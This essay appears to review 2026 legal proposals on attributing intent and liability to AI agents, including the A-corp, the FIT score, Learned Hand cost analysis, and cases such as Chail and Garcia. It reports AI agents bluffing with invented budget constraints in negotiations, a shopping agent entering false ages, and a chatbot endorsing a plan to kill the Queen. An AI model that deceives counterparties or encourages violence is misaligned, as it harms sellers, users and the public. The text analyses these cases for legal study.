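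The agent succeeded most often when it faced all four types of fault at once. Gervais and Nay think that minor faults led it to patch its existing approach, while severe ones forced it to start again, for instance by switching to another programming language. In some trials it gave up after writing complete code that the faulty computer couldn't run. Gervais and Nay compare these trials to attempted crimes, in which a person can have the required intent even though circumstances prevent success.

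The experiment supports a claim about persistence, but it was an easy test of whether the agent would keep its goal, because the agent had one clear task and no competing objective. An agent that abandoned its goal in 5% of cases would still have about an 8% chance of never doing so in 50 trials. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, also designed, ran and provisionally evaluated both experiments with little human steering.

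In the other experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence in 100 sessions, one instructed to keep the cost down and the other to maximise revenue. They always reached an agreement, usually in fewer than half the permitted rounds. They also invented budget limits and cost constraints that weren't in their instructions. Human negotiators do this too, and a principal is generally liable for false statements that an agent makes within its authority.

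It is less clear whether the software agents were trying to create a false belief. Bluffs about budgets are common in human negotiations, so a language model might produce one just by repeating a common pattern. A tester could tell the agent that the other side has already seen its real budget and see whether it still bluffs.

### Machine goals as evidence about people

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, use a machine's goals as evidence of what people intended, knew or neglected. They call their method a "permeable" legal fiction. A court would talk about the machine as if it were an agent, but only to examine the human choices behind it. They contrast this with corporate personhood, which can hide the individuals behind a company.

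Their method has three parts, each of which supplies evidence about a different element of fault:

| What the court examines | What it helps to prove | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Intent | Reward functions, other coded objectives, and the data used to adapt a model |
| Predictive processing | Foresight | Risk scores, logged warnings, and what the training data contained |
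| Safety architecture | Care, or the lack of it | Filters, human approval, and limits on what the system can do |

If a developer rewards a system for getting around copyright protections, Mukherjee and Chang would treat the reward as direct evidence that the developer specifically intended infringement. If the developer told the system to maximise user engagement at all costs, and it produced addictive content, they would see evidence of recklessness or negligence instead.

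To assess care, they use a formula from the American judge Learned Hand. A precaution is required if its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose a shopping agent's logs record an estimated 2% chance that an order will result in an illegal sale of alcohol, and such a sale would cost the seller $500. The expected loss is 0.02 × $500 = $10 an order, so a developer that omitted a $1 age check would have failed to take reasonable care. A court normally has to guess this probability, but here the system has estimated it.

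The first part of the method is limited because a reward function shows only what the developer chose to reward. The system may have learned to pursue something else, as the CoinRun program did. A shopping agent might learn to lie because its training rewarded completed orders, but its reward function would show only that the developer wanted completed orders. The method works best against a developer who deliberately chose a harmful goal. A court could then treat the reward function as an ordinary document, like an incriminating memo, without discussing the machine's agency.

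### A company run by AI systems

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that the law must also be able to act on AI agents directly. Owners can't supervise every decision an agent makes, since the purpose of having an agent is to delegate decisions. If an employee of a supermarket chain committed murder and the law could punish only the chain, the employee would have no legal reason to refrain. Arbel and colleagues want the law to give AI agents such reasons too.

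One proposal defines an agent by its behaviour, as an entity or group of entities that acts to achieve a relatively coherent set of goals. The agent doesn't need to be conscious or to fear a penalty. A fine can influence it as long as it recognises that losing money would make its goals harder to achieve.

It is hard to know which agent to fine, because a language model can divide a task among seventeen copies of itself, which may exist for only a few minutes. Arbel and colleagues give the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always takes the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. But if both are happy as long as either succeeds, the law has to punish them together. Whether the law counts agents separately or as one must therefore depend on their goals.

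Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or *A-corp*, a legal person that humans own and AI systems run. It would work as follows:

1. The owners register the A-corp under their own names and give it money.
2. An AI manager receives a secret digital key, which allows it to act for the A-corp.
3. The manager can issue limited permissions to other AI systems, such as permission to spend up to $100.
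4. Every action taken with the key or a permission counts as the A-corp's own. The A-corp can't argue that a subordinate system exceeded its instructions.
5. Victims can sue the A-corp and recover damages from its assets.

Arbel and colleagues expect this arrangement to produce coherent agents without anyone having to measure goals. AI systems need money and computing power to achieve anything, so a manager would share control only with systems whose goals it trusted. An A-corp whose manager chose badly would eventually run out of money.

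This prediction is about a market that doesn't exist yet, and it depends on how often wrongdoing is discovered. If a lie earns an A-corp $200 and carries a 10% chance of paying $1,000 in damages, the expected cost is $100, so an A-corp that only maximized profit would lie. The same is true of companies run by people, but an A-corp could repeat the calculation thousands of times a day.

An A-corp's owners would normally be liable only up to the amount they had invested. Courts could still hold them personally liable if they gave the A-corp too little money, mixed its funds with their own or used it to hide fraud. People who ordered the wrongdoing, or who were negligent in creating the AI system, would also remain liable.

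### A score for functional intent

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose measuring how far a system behaves like something with intentions. Their Functional Intentionality Test, or FIT, gives a system a score from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions:

- *purpose* (P): its behaviour is organised around a stable objective
- *foresight* (F): it anticipates the consequences of its actions
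- *volition* (V): it starts actions itself instead of only following prompts
- *temporal commitment* (T): it persists over time and through disturbances
- *coherence* (C): its steps and explanations fit its objective consistently

The result is the average:

FIT = (P + F + V + T + C) / 5

The average determines the system's level. If raters use whole numbers, the levels correspond to these totals:

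| Average | Total of the five scores | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.0 | 0–4 | 0 |
| 1.0 to below 2.0 | 5–9 | 1 |
| 2.0 to below 3.0 | 10–14 | 2 |
| 3.0 to below 3.6 | 15–17 | 3 |
| 3.6 or more | 18–20 | 4 |

Chiappetta and Mahari imagine a system that drafts contracts for a lawyer and scores about 3.0. Suppose one rater gives it a 2 for volition and a 3 on each of the other four dimensions. The average is 14 / 5 = 2.8, which puts the system at level 2. If another rater gives it a 3 for volition as well, the average is 3.0 and the system is at level 3. A one-point difference on one dimension therefore changes the system's level, and three more points would take it to level 4.

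Averaging also lets a high score on one dimension offset a low score on another. A rater who applied the definitions literally could give a thermostat 4 for both purpose and temporal commitment, because it keeps to one temperature through every disturbance. With 2 for coherence and 0 for foresight and volition, it would average 2.0 and reach level 2. A law that used only the levels might require human approval checkpoints for a thermostat.

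Chiappetta and Mahari describe FIT, a proposed test, as "not a validated benchmark". They call the thresholds provisional and say researchers still have to find out whether different raters would give the same scores.

The legal consequences are also milder than the name suggests. A high level indicates that people should supervise the system more closely, for example by approving important actions, restricting its tools or keeping detailed logs. It doesn't establish that the system intended anything in particular. A mistake about the level might add an unnecessary approval step, which is much less serious than a mistaken finding of fraud.

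### The whisky order under each proposal

The differences matter to the seller who accepted a false age:

| Proposal | Evidence the seller could use | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Gervais and Nay | The agent kept entering false ages until one worked | The user or the companies behind the agent, depending on what each controlled |
| Mukherjee and Chang | The developer's choice of rewards and safeguards, and any warnings in the logs | Whoever made the blameworthy choice, probably the developer |
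| Arbel and colleagues | The order carried the A-corp's digital certificate | The A-corp, from its own assets |
| Chiappetta and Mahari | The agent's score called for human approval of its orders, and nobody provided it | FIT doesn't decide this, but the evidence could support a claim for negligence |

Only Gervais and Nay would clearly let the agent's own goal replace a person's intent to deceive. The seller could sue the A-corp, but its status as a legal person doesn't by itself establish the intent that fraud requires.

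### Whether machines are like companies

Gervais and Nay, Mukherjee and Chang, and Arbel and colleagues all draw on how the law treats companies. But courts normally derive a company's intent from that of people. They attribute to the company the intent of an employee who was doing the company's work, or they add together what different employees knew. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, a court approved the second method because companies divide information among their staff. A company can therefore know something that no single employee knows, though some employee still knows each part of it.

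Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that corporate criminal liability presupposes a culpable human whose intent can be attributed to the company. There is no such person when an AI shopping agent lies and no human meant it to. An A-corp run entirely by AI systems would have this problem with every fraud claim.

Gervais and Nay reply that the law has never required intent to be "original". A company's intent is openly derived from something else, and nobody considers this a reason to let companies go free. This shows that a defendant doesn't need a mind of its own, but it leaves open whether the intent can come from something that also has no mind, which lawmakers would have to decide as a new question.

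The comparison is more convincing in contract law, where outward conduct already counts for more than private thoughts. It is least convincing in criminal law, so Gervais and Nay refuse to attribute guilt to machines.

Animals may be a closer comparison. A dog pursues goals and gets around obstacles, but the law doesn't attribute intent to it. An owner who knows a dog is dangerous is strictly liable for the harm it does. Gervais and Nay answer that AI systems differ from animals because people design their objectives. This is true of the objectives developers choose, but a goal that emerges unexpectedly from training is more like a dog's. If the aim is only to compensate the victim, strict liability could do that without a theory of machine intent.

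Recent cases about chatbots also suggest that courts can often manage without a concept of machine intent. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a mother sued over the death of her fourteen-year-old son, who had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. In 2025 the court allowed claims about the chatbot's design to go ahead without asking what the chatbot intended. Gervais and Nay present the case as support for their approach, although they admit that one could easily read too much into it. The case supports their claim that machine behaviour matters in law, but not their claim that courts need to call that behaviour intentional.

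### Who chooses the description

A machine's goal can depend on how an observer models it, which is a worrying basis for a legal judgment. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses an English case that shows the problem. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot he planned to kill the Queen, and it replied, "That's very wise." He was later caught in the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow. In English law, a few encouraging words can make the speaker an accessory to a crime if the speaker intended to encourage it.

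The chatbot's goal might have been to encourage the killing, to agree with its user, or to keep the conversation going. Its messages fit all three, but only the first would resemble the intent the law requires. Testers could tell the same chatbot about harmless plans, such as opening a bakery. If it responded just as enthusiastically, its goal would be poorly described as encouraging a crime.

Krook thinks a human who had sent those messages would probably have been guilty, but a chatbot can't be, because it has no legal personality or guilty mind. He would hold people liable instead. Users, for example, would be strictly liable for commonly known risks, and would commit a more serious offence if they knowingly bypassed an AI system's safeguards.

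Supporters of functional intent can point out that human actions also have many descriptions, as in Anscombe's example of the plank, and that courts handle this by using the description in the legal rule. A fraud rule concerns the seller's belief, so experts only have to test how well the goal of deceiving the seller predicts what the agent does, without identifying the machine's one true goal. The A-corp also sets the agent's boundaries in advance, because everything done with its key is its own act.

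These replies only partly solve the problem. Jurors use a lifetime of experience with people to infer what a person was trying to do, but they have no comparable experience with language models. They may see a plan to deceive when a tester would find only a tendency to agree. A court that relied on a machine's goal would therefore need evidence from experiments as well as a transcript.

### Designing around the rules

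Companies have an incentive to build systems that fall just below a legal threshold. Chiappetta and Mahari want developers to adjust their designs, for instance by limiting a system's memory to reduce its temporal commitment, or limiting its planning to reduce its foresight. In many cases this would make the system safer. For example, a developer who stops a shopping agent from filling in ages avoids liability by removing the danger.

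But a lower score can also mean a worse system. If the developer of the contract-drafting system limits its planning, its foresight score might fall from 3 to 2. Its average would then drop from 3.0 to 2.8, putting it at level 2, where it may need less supervision. Yet it would be less likely to notice that a clause will harm the client. Chiappetta and Mahari partly anticipate this, since they recommend restricting long tasks when a system is persistent but has little foresight. The five separate scores are more useful than the average for deciding when to impose such restrictions.

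A company could also divide a shopping agent into several programs, such as one that reads the shop's website, one that plans the purchase and one that fills in the forms. The third enters a false age on instructions from the second, which never communicates with the seller. If the two were tested separately, neither might appear to be deceiving anyone. Mukherjee and Chang would map all the people, organisations and programs involved and trace how each contributed to the harm. Under the A-corp scheme, the division would make no difference if all three programs used the same A-corp's permissions. The company could still set up three A-corps, although Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding them to discourage this.

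The simplest way to avoid a finding of intent is to keep no records. Gervais and Nay would let courts draw conclusions against a company that controlled a system but can't explain what the system did. They also support rules requiring logs and reviews after accidents. Without such rules, the seller in the whisky case might never learn that the agent had tried several ages.

### Whether people escape blame

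Many opponents of legal personhood for AI fear that it would protect the people responsible. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons", but the European Commission didn't adopt the idea. Critics cited by Mukherjee and Chang warned that an electronic person would take over human responsibilities even though nobody could truly punish it.

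Blame can already be misplaced, even though the law does not treat AI systems as legal persons. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. They charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The charge had a basis, since investigators found that the driver had been distracted, but the engineers and managers who designed the system were not similarly charged.

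Gervais and Nay reply that their approach makes it harder for people to escape liability, because the machine is never the defendant and a company can't defend itself by saying that the system acted independently. Mukherjee and Chang could give the same reply, as could Chiappetta and Mahari, because they also keep liability with people and companies.

The A-corp is more open to the objection. If its owner gives it $1,000 and it causes a loss of $50,000, the victim loses at least $49,000 unless a court holds the owner personally liable. Arbel and colleagues argue that making owners pay for harm they couldn't have prevented doesn't deter anything, and that limited liability would encourage people to register their agents. They are willing to extend owners' liability if experience shows it is necessary.

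Their deterrence argument leaves out the victim, who needs compensation whether or not the owner could have prevented the harm. A business can refuse to deal with an A-corp that has too little money, but a pedestrian can't choose which delivery robot to be hit by. Gervais and Nay suggest compulsory insurance and compensation funds for harm from AI systems, and either would make the A-corp much easier to defend.

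Courts that rely on functional intent could also blame people too much. A user who carefully asks for a bottle of whisky, and has no reason to expect a lie, might be liable for fraud because of a goal that the agent developed on its own. Gervais and Nay are willing to treat conduct as intentional for some purposes but not others. Under that approach, a court could order the user or the developer to compensate the seller, but reserve punitive damages for people who knew about the deception and let it continue.
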